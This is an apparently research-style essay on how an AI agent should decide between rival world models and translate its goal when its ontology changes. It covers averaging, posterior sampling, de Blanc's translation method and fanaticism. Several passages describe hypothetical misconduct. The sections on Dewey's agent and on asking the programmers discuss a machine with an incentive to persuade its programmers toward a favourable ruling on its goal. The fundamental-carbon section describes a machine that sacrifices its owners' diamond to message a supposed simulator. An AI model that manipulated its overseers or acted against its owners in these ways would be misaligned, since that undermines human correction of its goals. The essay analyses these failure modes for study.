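An agent that averages with a fixed exchange rate avoids the bad plan, even if the rate is arbitrary. Let a tonne under B be worth $r$ tonnes under A. After a result in favour of A, process p beats process s only if $r$ is below 1/2. After a result in favour of B, process q beats process s only if $r$ is above 2. No single rate satisfies both conditions, so the agent never takes both gambles. Gustafsson thinks this might make averaging the best available approach.

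### Experiments and arguments

The evidence in Gustafsson's cases is a philosophical argument. Nobody knows the error rate of philosophical arguments, and measuring it would require a set of ethical questions with known answers. Someone uncertain about ethics could therefore doubt that she is ever in the situation he describes. A machine uncertain about physics has less reason to doubt this, because rival theories of matter usually give definite probabilities for the results of an experiment. The machine can use these to work out how reliable a test is before running it, and it can often choose when to run it.

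This also makes one step in the argument easier to accept. The sum that gives 3 + 4ε uses the probability that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true. It might seem strange for the truth of an ethical theory to affect this probability, and Gustafsson considers an alternative in which it stays at 1/2. He rejects the alternative because the resulting principle would sometimes forbid maximizing expected value even when the exchange rates were sound. A physical test hardly raises this question, because its results depend on how matter behaves.

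So the argument is stronger for ontologies, but only where experiments can reduce the uncertainty. No measurement will settle whether carbon-14 should count as diamond, and no observation can separate two of Hibbard's programs that give every history the same probability. Here the machine's position is much closer to the philosopher's. Testing can also make committing less risky, because a machine with easy and accurate tests will soon have a favourite it can rely on. The rule does most harm when the evidence is strong enough to change the favourite but too weak to justify relying on the new one.

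### The cost of predicting with one model

An agent also needs predictions, and a fairly precise theory describes what it loses by taking them from a single model. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) studies a predictor that sees a sequence one symbol at a time and assigns probabilities to the next symbol. The predictor has a possibly infinite list of models, each with a prior weight. After every observation, it selects the most probable model by the same formula as Hibbard's agent, except that its models do not take actions as input.

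The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If $w$ is the true model's prior weight, the total expected error over the whole infinite sequence has these limits:

$$\text{full mixture: } \ln\frac{1}{w} \qquad\qquad \text{single best model: } \frac{21}{w}$$

The limit on the total error of the mixture, which averages all the models' predictions weighted by credence, comes from Ray Solomonoff. If the true model is a 20-bit program with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the mixture's total error is at most about 14, while the limit for the single best model is about 22 million. Both predictors converge on the true probabilities if the true model is on the list.

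These are upper limits, and a single model often does much better. But Poland and Hutter show that the dependence on $1/w$ is unavoidable in general. One of their examples, restated here with a lamp instead of a string of digits, has 100 equally probable theories. One theory says the lamp never fails, and each of the other 99 says it fails permanently on a different day from day 1 to day 99. In fact it never fails. The predictor in this example compares the best theory on which the lamp stays lit today with the best one on which it fails today. The two have equal weight, so it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 every day for 99 days, and its total error is 49.5. The mixture adds up all the theories on which the lamp stays lit, so it gives that outcome a probability of 0.99 on the first day, and its total error is only about 1.3.

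The predictor goes wrong because the credence in the lamp staying lit is spread over many theories, much as My Favourite Theory can go wrong when a family of theories splits into versions. The damage is less serious in another example, where the models are coins with slightly different biases. The total error is again roughly proportional to $1/w$, but most of it consists of tiny errors over a very long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (2006) examines which classes of models keep the total error small.

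There is a similar limit for decisions. Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that an agent who knew the true model would lose a total of $L$. An agent that acts on the single best model loses at most

$$L + 2\sqrt{\frac{42L}{w}} + \frac{42}{w}.$$

The average extra loss per decision therefore tends to zero. The mixture's extra loss also grows at most with the square root of $L$, according to *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003), and Poland and Hutter note that the mixture's bound is smaller. These results assume that the agent's decisions do not affect what it observes next, so they do not cover a machine that ruins its only furnace.

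The most probable model may also never settle. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, the lead alternates between two models forever with probability at least 3/4. This is harmless for a predictor, because the two models' predictions become almost identical. It could be a problem for a machine whose two leading ontologies contain different objects, since it might keep rebuilding its equipment. Poland and Hutter prove that the lead settles if, under every model, successive observations are independent and no possible observation has a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

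### Committing to a model drawn at random

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the case for the mixture, which is that Solomonoff's method has the lowest cumulative prediction error when averaged over all computable environments. AIXI plans with such a mixture, but predicting well from past data does not guarantee that an agent will explore enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if it starts with a bad prior, and mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy.

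Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, is a temporary form of commitment. The agent draws one model at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if that model were true. It then updates its credences and draws again. In the diamond example, the machine would run process a with probability 0.40, process b with probability 0.35 and process g with probability 0.25. This is a poor rule for a single batch, because the credence-weighted average yield is 5.3 tonnes and the machine can never choose process h, which guarantees 6.

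The machine that acts on a drawn theory does better over many batches. Processes a, b and g each yield diamond under only one theory, so each batch either confirms the drawn theory or rules it out. After at most two empty batches, only one theory remains. Over 20 batches the machine makes at least 180 tonnes if A or B is true, and more if C is. A machine that always ran process h would make 120 tonnes and learn nothing about which theory is true, because that process has the same yield under all three. Playing safe can therefore lose output over many batches even when it looks like the better choice for a single batch.

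My Favourite Theory would find the true theory just as reliably in this example. It does worse when the favourite's best process produces no useful evidence. Suppose process h were the best one under A, and the machine had a credence of 0.90 in A and 0.10 in C. If it followed its favourite, it would run h forever. With posterior sampling, it would try process g in about one batch in ten until it found out whether C was true.

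*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the most general result about this method. Its agent has a countable list of possible environments that includes the true one. The agent draws an environment from the list, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon is a period long enough to contain nearly all the weight the agent gives to future rewards. The paper proves that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero, whichever environment on the list is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that a Bayes-optimal agent, which plans with the full mixture, doesn't achieve this in all computable environments.

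The proof works because the agent's credence gradually concentrates on environments that it cannot distinguish from the true one. A policy that is best in one of these will be nearly best in the true environment. The agent may still make bad mistakes indefinitely, although their probability tends to zero. In an example from the paper, a rewarding path might open at some unknown time, so the agent has to keep checking it. If the path never opens, the agent loses some reward with each check.

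The theorem also doesn't rule out irreversible mistakes. An agent that falls into a trap where every action is equally bad counts as acting optimally from then on. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains something valuable. They prove a stronger result only for environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. In those environments, the agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment) grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

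Even without traps, an agent can lose a lot of reward while it learns. Another of their examples resembles a choice between process h and many specialised processes. One safe option always gives a reward slightly below 1. Exactly one of $n$ others gives 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent using posterior sampling tries about $n/2$ options before it finds the best. With 100 such options and a safe reward of 0.999, it loses about 50 units of reward over 100 steps, whereas always taking the safe option loses 0.1.

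Recent work gives more exact rates for simpler environments, in which the agent goes through repeated episodes that each start afresh. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) prove that the regret of standard posterior sampling, averaged over true models drawn from the agent's own prior, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors and some extra regret at the start, this is the best rate any method can guarantee for all priors. Earlier proofs of comparably sharp bounds required restrictions such as independence between parts of the model. Goo and Hong's result covers any prior, which matters for ontologies because a discovery about matter in one experiment usually changes what an agent should expect in others.

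Their result does not bound the regret in a single fixed environment, which may be one the prior treats as very unlikely. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* that no worst-case bound of that kind is known for the standard method. They also point out that the best policy for the drawn model may be a poor way to gather information. In their variant, the agent checks whether that policy is also optimal in the model estimated directly from the data. If it is, the agent follows the estimated model's best policy. If not, it spends the episode on a fixed exploratory policy. When the true environment has a single best policy, the variant's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

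These results about posterior sampling all concern a reward that the agent observes. If a machine values diamond itself, and two of its ontologies predict the same observations but imply different amounts of diamond, it will keep sampling both ontologies and changing how it makes diamond each time it switches. The theorems do not show that its policy approaches the best one for making diamond.

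## Averaging value across ontologies

To maximize expected choiceworthiness, an agent with credence $p_i$ in ontology $i$ and translated utility $u_i$ there gives policy $x$ the score

$$V(x)=\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i \mid x].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_i$ uses ontology $i$'s predictions. The agent therefore averages twice, first over what might happen if $i$ is true and then over the ontologies.

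In the diamond example, each theory predicts a definite yield, so only the second average matters. Process a scores 0.40 × 10 = 4, process b scores 3.5, process h scores 6 and process g scores 0.25 × 40 = 10, so the machine runs process g, which has a 0.75 probability of making no diamond. Averaging isn't necessarily cautious, because one very large yield can determine the choice even when the theory that predicts it is improbable. Process g scores higher than h as long as the credence in C is above 0.15.

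The result also depends on units. If a tonne under C is worth $r$ tonnes under A or B, process g scores $10r$ and process h scores $4.5 + 1.5r$, so g wins only if $r$ is above about 0.53. Adding a constant to every entry in C's column would not change the ranking, because it would raise all four scores equally. MacAskill and colleagues therefore require the theories to be unit-comparable but not to share a zero.

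### How de Blanc translates a goal

De Blanc worked out his method for finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action $x$, moves to a new state with probabilities given by the matrix $T^x$, and produces an observation. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and observations.

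To translate the goal, the agent needs a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map runs backwards because the original utility function only accepts old states. It is also probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The translated utility of a new state $s$ is the average utility of the old states $t$ that correspond to it:

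$$u_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,u_0(t).$$

There are many such maps, and de Blanc chooses among them by testing how well each model can simulate the other. Start with a state in the new model, map it to the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back using a second map, $\psi$. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for a state that starts in the old model, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. His program looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

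$$\sum_x\left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi)+D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\right]+D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)+D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the matrices' columns, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrices' dimensions clash. The version here follows his description in words.)

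He tried the method on his four-cell corridor, where the agent's goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should clearly still aim for the right end or, at a stretch, for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step until it could improve them no further. It stopped at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

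| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as he hoped. This is a fairly easy test, because the agent can see the right end in both models and the method favours maps that preserve observations. Goals in the middle of the corridor are harder. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five cells and about 0.5 to the third.

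De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old corridor, where the two middle cells return to themselves with probability of about 0.85, but not for the middle cell of the new corridor, which returns to itself with probability of only 0.276 because the old model has no single middle cell.

Translated utility is an average of old utilities, so it always lies between the utilities of the worst and best old states. If the designers' original model had no state with more than 10 tonnes of diamond, the machine could not value process g's output under C at more than 10. Process g would then average at most 2.5, and the machine would run process h. This limit may be too strict, because it seems a diamond machine should be able to assign higher utilities under a theory that allows much more diamond.

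De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths, and both problems would probably arise with real theories of matter.

### Choosing when the corridor's length is uncertain

De Blanc's agent has already accepted the five-cell model. Suppose instead that an agent at the left end assigns probability 0.6 to the four-cell model and 0.4 to the five-cell model. It must decide in advance how many times to move right, without seeing where it is. Under either model, the translated utility of finishing at the right end is 1, and each move subtracts 0.01.

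Three moves reach the end only if there are four cells, so their expected value is 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57. Four moves reach it in both cases, since an agent that tries to walk past the end stays where it is, so their expected value is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. An agent that averages makes four moves. An agent that commits to the four-cell model makes three, because a fourth move would only lose 0.01 under that model, and so it gives up a 0.4 probability of reaching the end.

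This choice hardly depends on the exchange rate between the models. Four moves are better by 0.99 if there are five cells and worse by 0.01 if there are four. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, three moves would be better only if a unit of value under the five-cell model were worth less than about 1/66 of a unit under the four-cell model. In the diamond example, the choice changes once a tonne under C is worth about half a tonne under A. So an agent that averages doesn't always need a precise common scale, and before acting it can work out how precise the scale must be.

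MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about values that seem impossible to compare. In their example, Rebecca is evenly divided between the view that a good life is one of pleasure and the view that it is one of self-realization. She can choose a life of great pleasure with almost no self-realization, a life of extreme dedication with almost no pleasure, or a middle path on which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she should clearly take the middle path, and this judgment doesn't require knowing how many cocktails a morning of contemplation is worth.

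### The argument from analogy

The main positive argument for averaging starts from uncertainty about facts, which expected utility theory handles by averaging. MacAskill and colleagues point out that one can sort propositions in many ways, such as by whether they are necessary or contingent, or whether they are about biology. None of these distinctions changes how a person should decide when she is unsure whether a proposition is true. They argue that it would be arbitrary if moral propositions were the only exception.

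It makes sense to assign a probability to utilitarianism even if moral truths are necessary, because people can be uncertain about necessary truths. The digits of π are necessary, for example, but someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth decimal digit should give a credence of 0.1 to its being a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to investigate which kind she had before ordering dinner, perhaps at great expense, which seems absurd.

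The argument is stronger for ontologies, because much of the uncertainty needs no analogy. Whether theory A or theory B is true is a question about matter, and expected utility theory recommends averaging over the answers. Sophie's difficulty also arises for the diamond machine. If the machine is unsure how much diamond a lump contains, it may not know whether its uncertainty is about the lump's structure or about what "diamond" should mean for matter of that kind.

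It also helps that the translated utilities all come from one goal, but that doesn't guarantee they share a scale. Suppose that one carbon atom in A is a cluster of four smaller bodies in C, each of which fits the designers' description of carbon. A translation that counts the smaller bodies gives four times as much diamond as one that counts the clusters. Both translations come from the same original definition and rank the four processes identically under C. But if the yields in C's column count smaller bodies and the designers would have wanted to count clusters, $r$ is 1/4 and the machine should run h instead of g.

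So the argument supports averaging once every outcome has a value on a common scale, but it doesn't provide that scale. De Blanc's method provides one by giving every new state a value in the original units. But it matches states by how they behave, and two states that behave alike may still differ in what the designers cared about.

The analogy does not require a plain average either. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a rational agent should give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak allows, and say only that an agent should treat risk the same way under both kinds of uncertainty. The diamond machine's choice depends on how it treats risk. In one simple version of Buchak's theory, a probability $p$ of doing better than the worst outcome counts as only $p^2$. Process g is then worth $0.25^2 \times 40 = 2.5$, so the machine chooses h, which guarantees 6 tonnes.

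### Dewey's agent

An agent can also average over goals directly. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed one that starts with a pool of possible utility functions. As LessWrong's *Value learning* explains, he objected to reward signals, for much the same reason as de Blanc. His alternative resembles AIXI but weights all the utility functions in the pool by their probabilities. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

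$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations and $U$ is a utility function from the pool. The first probability says how likely a history is if the agent takes the action, given what has already happened. The second says how much credence the agent would have in each utility function after that history. *Value learners & wireheading* introduces this design with a drone that can take a sandwich to its customer's workplace or home. Evidence about where the customer is could shift the drone's credence from a utility function that rewards one delivery to a function that rewards the other.

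Dewey's agent never has to find diamond in an unfamiliar model, because every utility function in the pool takes histories as input. But someone still has to write functions that recover the amount of diamond from a record of observations, which is the translation problem in another form. The functions must also share one scale to be summed.

The formula scores each future with the credences that the agent would have in that future. This can give the agent a reason to influence which utility function it ends up with. Suppose the diamond machine's programmers will eventually rule on whether smaller bodies or clusters count under C. If the machine scores each future by the ruling made there, it does best in futures where they count smaller bodies, so it has an incentive to talk them into that answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) gives conditions under which this problem arises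 for some kinds of agent, and an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. An honest experiment on matter is safer in this respect, because an agent that updates by Bayes's rule can't expect a test to raise its credence in C on average, whatever result it would like.

### Three models of one economy

Central banks face a similar choice between rival models, and economists have measured how much performance is lost by averaging across them. Levin and Williams (2003) compared three models of the US economy in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*. In the first, inflation and output depend on what people expect to happen, and any persistence comes from outside shocks. In the second, both depend only on past values, and a change in interest rates takes several years to have its full effect. The third combines both kinds of behaviour.

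In each model the central bank sets a short-term interest rate using a formula with three adjustable coefficients. These determine how strongly it responds to its own previous rate, to inflation and to the output gap, which is the difference between actual and potential output. The bank tries to minimize the loss

$$L=\mathrm{Var}(\text{inflation})+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{output gap})+\varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{change in interest rate}).$$

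Levin and Williams tested twelve combinations of the weights $\lambda$ and $\varphi$. They first found the best coefficients for each model and tried them in the other two. Then they found the coefficients with the lowest average loss across all three, giving each model equal weight, and those with the lowest maximum loss, which is the maximin choice. The next table gives the results for $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. Each entry is the percentage by which the loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable in that model.

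| Coefficients chosen for | Forward-looking model | Backward-looking model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4 | unstable | 48 |
| Backward-looking model | 50 | 1 | 32 |
| Mixed model | 24 | 581 | 10 |
| Lowest average loss | 26 | 12 | 15 |
| Lowest maximum loss | 27 | 89 | 10 |

With these weights, the actual loss in the 1970s was about 125 per cent higher than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams therefore consider an excess of 25 or even 50 per cent satisfactory, and anything far above 100 per cent unacceptable. A bank that commits to the forward-looking model does 22 percentage points better than the averaging bank if that model is true, but destabilizes the economy if the backward-looking model is true. A bank that commits to the backward-looking model takes a much smaller risk. The risk of committing therefore depends heavily on which model is judged most probable.

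The instability comes from the response to the previous interest rate. The best coefficient is 1.5 in the forward-looking model, where people anticipate the bank's later moves, and 0.1 in the backward-looking model, where large coefficients make the economy unstable. The averaging bank uses 0.6. Like process h, this compromise works tolerably under all of the models, though it isn't the best policy under any of them. Levin and Williams add that the same coefficients would remain nearly optimal for a bank with very different credences in the three models. They also tested the coefficients in five other models of the economy, where the excess loss ranged from 5 to 52 per cent.

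Averaging works less well when the bank cares only about inflation and interest rates ($\lambda = 0$). The average loss is 57 to 75 per cent above the best achievable, depending on $\varphi$. In the backward-looking model, the bank can affect inflation only through output, so it needs to respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two models, it should hardly respond to the gap. No single coefficient does well in all three, so there is no good compromise for averaging to find.

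The study is relevant to ontologies because all three models contain inflation, output and an interest rate, so one loss function can apply to each. Levin and Williams acknowledge that using the same loss function is an assumption. If the bank's real goal is household welfare, economists can derive the right value of $\lambda$ from a model of how households and firms behave. That value is about 0.01 if firms' pricing contracts last for random periods and about 1 if they last for fixed ones. The backward-looking model has no formal account of household behaviour, so economists cannot derive household welfare from it. A bank that wanted to maximize welfare would therefore face a small ontological crisis. Since the compromise works well when $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more and poorly when it is zero, how the bank translates welfare into a value of $\lambda$ could determine whether averaging succeeds.

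### Asking instead of averaging

Arbital's advice to consult the programmers is also an objection to averaging over translations. A program that searches a new world model for diamond might find several things that fit the description. The machine should not then optimize a probability-weighted mix of them, as if one were the true match and it just didn't know which.

The diamond example suggests a reason for this advice. Suppose the machine gives equal weight to counting smaller bodies and counting clusters under C. A tonne under C is then worth either 1 tonne or 0.25 tonnes under A, which averages 0.625. Process g scores 6.25 and process h about 5.4, so the machine runs g. But it could equally well use C's tonne as the unit. A tonne under A is then worth either 1 or 4 tonnes under C, which averages 2.5. Process g now scores 10 and process h 12.75, so the machine runs h, even though only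 the unit has changed. De Blanc's method would avoid this by always using the original ontology's units. This is a reasonable convention, but it is hard to show that it is more than a convention.

If the programmers answer the question, the choice no longer depends on the unit. If they say that smaller bodies count, g is better in either unit, and if they say that clusters count, h is. But they can't tell the machine which theory of matter is true. Even a machine that always asks what its goal means needs some rule for its remaining uncertainty about physics, and the argument from analogy is strongest there.

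A machine that asks its programmers must also avoid steering their answer. Arbital lists this as an open problem and suggests analysing agents that treat what counts as diamond as a historical fact that their future actions can't change. Such a machine would gain nothing by persuading its programmers to count smaller bodies.

The article also identifies a possible problem with its own proposal: the machine's goal now includes consulting the programmers, and "programmer" is also a term in an ontology. If the machine believed that programmers consisted of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them. The designers could define programmers by what appears on a particular webcam, but that definition would fail when the machine got a new camera. Arbital suggests that the machine might be able to identify them as the agents that caused its code to exist.

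An anonymous commenter on the article disputes the worry, arguing that the machine can use the same method under its new physics that it first used to learn what a programmer is, and that its beliefs about who the programmers are will more likely adjust along with its beliefs about matter. A follow-up reports that Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently. The objection is convincing for a machine that learned the concept from experience, since a discovery about quarks doesn't make people harder to recognise. It doesn't help a machine whose designers wrote "programmer" into its first ontology by hand, as de Blanc's programmers do with their goal.

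## When an improbable ontology decides the choice

The averaging machine prefers process g to the safe process, h, whenever its credence in theory C is above 0.15. If g would make 40,000 tonnes under C instead of 40, a credence of 0.00015 would be enough.

An improbable ontology can also decide the choice even when very little is at stake under it, if the agent's goal refers to nothing in the ontologies it considers more probable.

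### Extreme stakes

In ethics this is the problem of fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong on that view, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, however small his credence in the view. But he should also give some credence to a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so refraining has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity too. Averaging cannot rank options that each have some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong.

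An agent that considers enough environments can reach the same impasse even if no outcome has infinite value. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved this under four assumptions.

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every rule by which a program could turn the agent's past actions into its next observation.
- There is a computable way to get, from the description of any such environment, a positive number no greater than its probability. This stops the probabilities from shrinking too fast.
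- Utility depends only on the agent's whole sequence of observations.
- Utility is computably unbounded from above. A program can read the beginning of some sequences and guarantee a minimum utility for every continuation, and there is no limit to how high these guarantees go.

The expected utility of any policy is then either undefined or infinite. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, it is undefined.

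The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before halting. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints one of these largest numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers at least as much utility as the number printed. The utilities grow like $B$, while the probabilities shrink no faster than a computable rate. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 infinitely often, so the sum has no finite value. More evidence would not help, because these environments fit the agent's history.

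The environments in the proof probably do not cancel out when the agent compares two policies, even though they produce the same observations whatever the agent does. One could alter each environment so that it gives its reward only after a particular action, and infinitely many of them would then favour each action.

An earlier theorem by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, covers a simpler agent that enters a number and receives a number back. For this agent, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

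Neither theorem applies directly to a machine that values diamond itself, because both assume that utility depends on observations. De Blanc regards this as perhaps his most questionable assumption, and likens it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. But if the machine gave some credence to every program that describes a world, and could count the diamond in each, the same construction seems to work with tonnes of diamond in place of utility. A machine with only three theories always has a finite expected tonnage, because it adds only three finite terms, but theory C can still decide its choice at a credence of 0.00015.

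### Replies to extreme stakes

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since it guarantees that the average exists. Suppose the machine values $T$ tonnes of diamond at $T/(T+10)$, which never reaches 1. Process h is then worth 0.375 under every theory, so C decides the choice only if its credence is above 0.375, however much diamond g would make. With $T/(T+1{,}000{,}000)$ instead, a yield of 40,000 tonnes would decide the choice at a credence of about 0.00016, which is close to the credence needed with no bound. A high bound therefore keeps the average finite but gives little protection against improbable theories.

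A low bound also has drawbacks. MacAskill and colleagues note that bounded theories make choices depend oddly on the past and give bizarre advice near the bound. With the first formula, a machine that already has 990 tonnes values them at 0.99. It would refuse to stake them on a 99 per cent chance of a billion tonnes, because the gamble is worth slightly less than 0.99. If $T$ includes diamond that already exists on distant planets, the machine would also need to know about those planets before it could decide how to run its furnace.

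De Blanc's translation method sets a similar limit, because it never assigns a new state a higher value than the best state in the original model. His other suggestions are to consider fewer environments or to use an uncomputable utility function. His example of such a function assigns value to a sequence of observations by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite.

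Other replies limit how much any one ontology can influence the choice. If the machine rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1, process g scores 0.25 whether it would make 40 tonnes or 40,000. Process h scores at least 0.45 and wins. The Borda rule also favours h. MacAskill and colleagues suggest this rule for absolutism, on the view that an absolutist theory ranks acts without measuring how far apart they are. Under Nash bargaining, if the parties can agree on lotteries and each gets nothing without an agreement, the probability of g never exceeds 0.25, which is C's credence.

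These rules seem too cautious when the theories describe the same material. A one-in-four chance of 40,000 tonnes is surely worth giving up 6 tonnes, and a rule that treats 40,000 tonnes the same as 40 ignores a difference the machine's owners care about. Rules that rescale value are also still vulnerable to Gustafsson's argument about plans that are worse under every theory.

MacAskill and colleagues mention another solution for Doug. Utilitarianism and absolutism need not assign the same value to saving a life. They might instead assign the same badness to a lie, in which case saving ten lives matters far more than the lie under utilitarianism and is only a tie-breaker under absolutism. If Doug gives this comparison even about a hundredth of his credence in absolutism, averaging favors lying. This solution depends on there being no settled exchange rate between the theories, so it is much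 less available to the diamond machine if theories A and C describe the same lumps.

One could also accept the result, as Ross suggested in one of his two replies to fanaticism. His other reply was that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such extreme theories. MacAskill and colleagues think this second reply is overconfident, since one can easily imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all one's intellectual peers coming to believe it after long reflection. Doug can't simply accept the result either, because with infinities on both sides the calculation doesn't give one. MacAskill and colleagues add that infinite stakes also cause problems for ordinary decisions under factual uncertainty, and they expect whatever solves the problem there to solve it in ethics.

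Accepting the result is more reasonable when the stakes are finite, but the machine's choice would change if the right credence were 0.00014 rather than 0.00015, and it is hard to see what evidence about theories of matter could distinguish the two. The usual defence of improbable bets, that their gains exceed their losses on average over many independent tries, doesn't help either, because process g fails every time if C is false.

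A machine that commits to its most probable ontology ignores C's stakes because it selects the ontology by credence alone. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, proposed instead choosing which ethical theory to act on by considering both its probability and its disparity, the gap between its best option and the average of the others. In the diamond table, the disparity is 8 tonnes under A and 38 under C. Multiplying by credence gives 3.2 for A and 9.5 for C, so a machine that selected its ontology this way would commit to C and run process g.

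### A machine that values only fundamental carbon

Suppose Arbital's diamond maker, which considers only universes of classical atoms, operates in the real world and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the machine's webcam. The machine then tries to make more diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

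A machine with better physics could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.999 to N, an ontology of nuclei and quantum fields, and 0.001 to F, in which carbon atoms are fundamental and a computer simulates everything the machine sees. Its utility function counts only fundamental carbon, so every outcome under N has the same utility, $k$. A policy $x$ has the score

$$V(x)=0.001\,\mathbb{E}_F[u_F \mid x]+0.999\,k.$$

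The last term is the same for every policy, because nothing the machine does can change which ontology is true. The term therefore doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and the machine chooses as it would if its credence in N were zero. This holds for any value of $k$ and any credence in N below 1.

Suppose the machine can either run a press or send messages to whoever operates the computer. Under N, the press would make 10 tonnes of what the machine's owners call diamond, but under F it would make only simulated diamond. The messages would add an average of one kilogram of fundamental diamond under F and achieve nothing under N. The machine sends the messages, because their expected advantage is one gram. A low bound on utility would not help, since little is at stake under F. F decides the choice only because the machine is indifferent between all outcomes under N.

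The equivalence applies to choices, not beliefs. The machine with 0.999 credence in N predicts experiments correctly, but if offered a bet on quarks with winnings in fundamental carbon, it would bet against quarks, because it could collect only if F were true. The difference in beliefs would matter if the programmers found a way to translate "diamond" into N. This machine would immediately start basing its choices mainly on N, while the one restricted to classical atoms could not, because it would have no credence in N.

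### Ontologies that give no guidance

An ontology might contain nothing of value, and so give the machine no reason to prefer one act to another. Under N, for example, it might be physically impossible for anything like diamond to form. The machine would then be right to do what is best under F, because it could not achieve anything under N. If it commits to N, all its acts are tied, and simple My Favourite Theory allows any of them. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties, it follows F instead. In a parliament of 1,000 delegates, the 999 who represent N have no reason to vote, so F's single delegate decides. The Nash formula has to be changed, because no agreement is an improvement under N. N's factor is therefore zero, which makes the product zero for every act. If N is left out of the product, the machine again follows F.

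A failed translation can produce the same numbers even though N contains plenty of diamond. Every rule then makes the same choice as before, but the owners lose 10 tonnes for an expected gram. The machine might detect the failure by applying its utility function to the stones its designers used as examples. If it counts no diamond in any of them, it is more likely that the translation failed than that none of the stones was ever diamond.

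Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep counting, but according to the article there is no known formula that produces this behaviour in general. De Blanc's maps between models are at least a partial candidate. Arbital also suggests searching each new model for anything that fits a description of diamond, or identifying diamond as the cause of pictures of diamonds. The second suggestion has a security problem, because distant superintelligences could simulate many copies of the machine and so make themselves the most probable cause of what it sees. A commenter on the article argues that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example, which tempts designers to write a model of the world by hand, and that everyone already regards handwritten models as a dead end for real systems.

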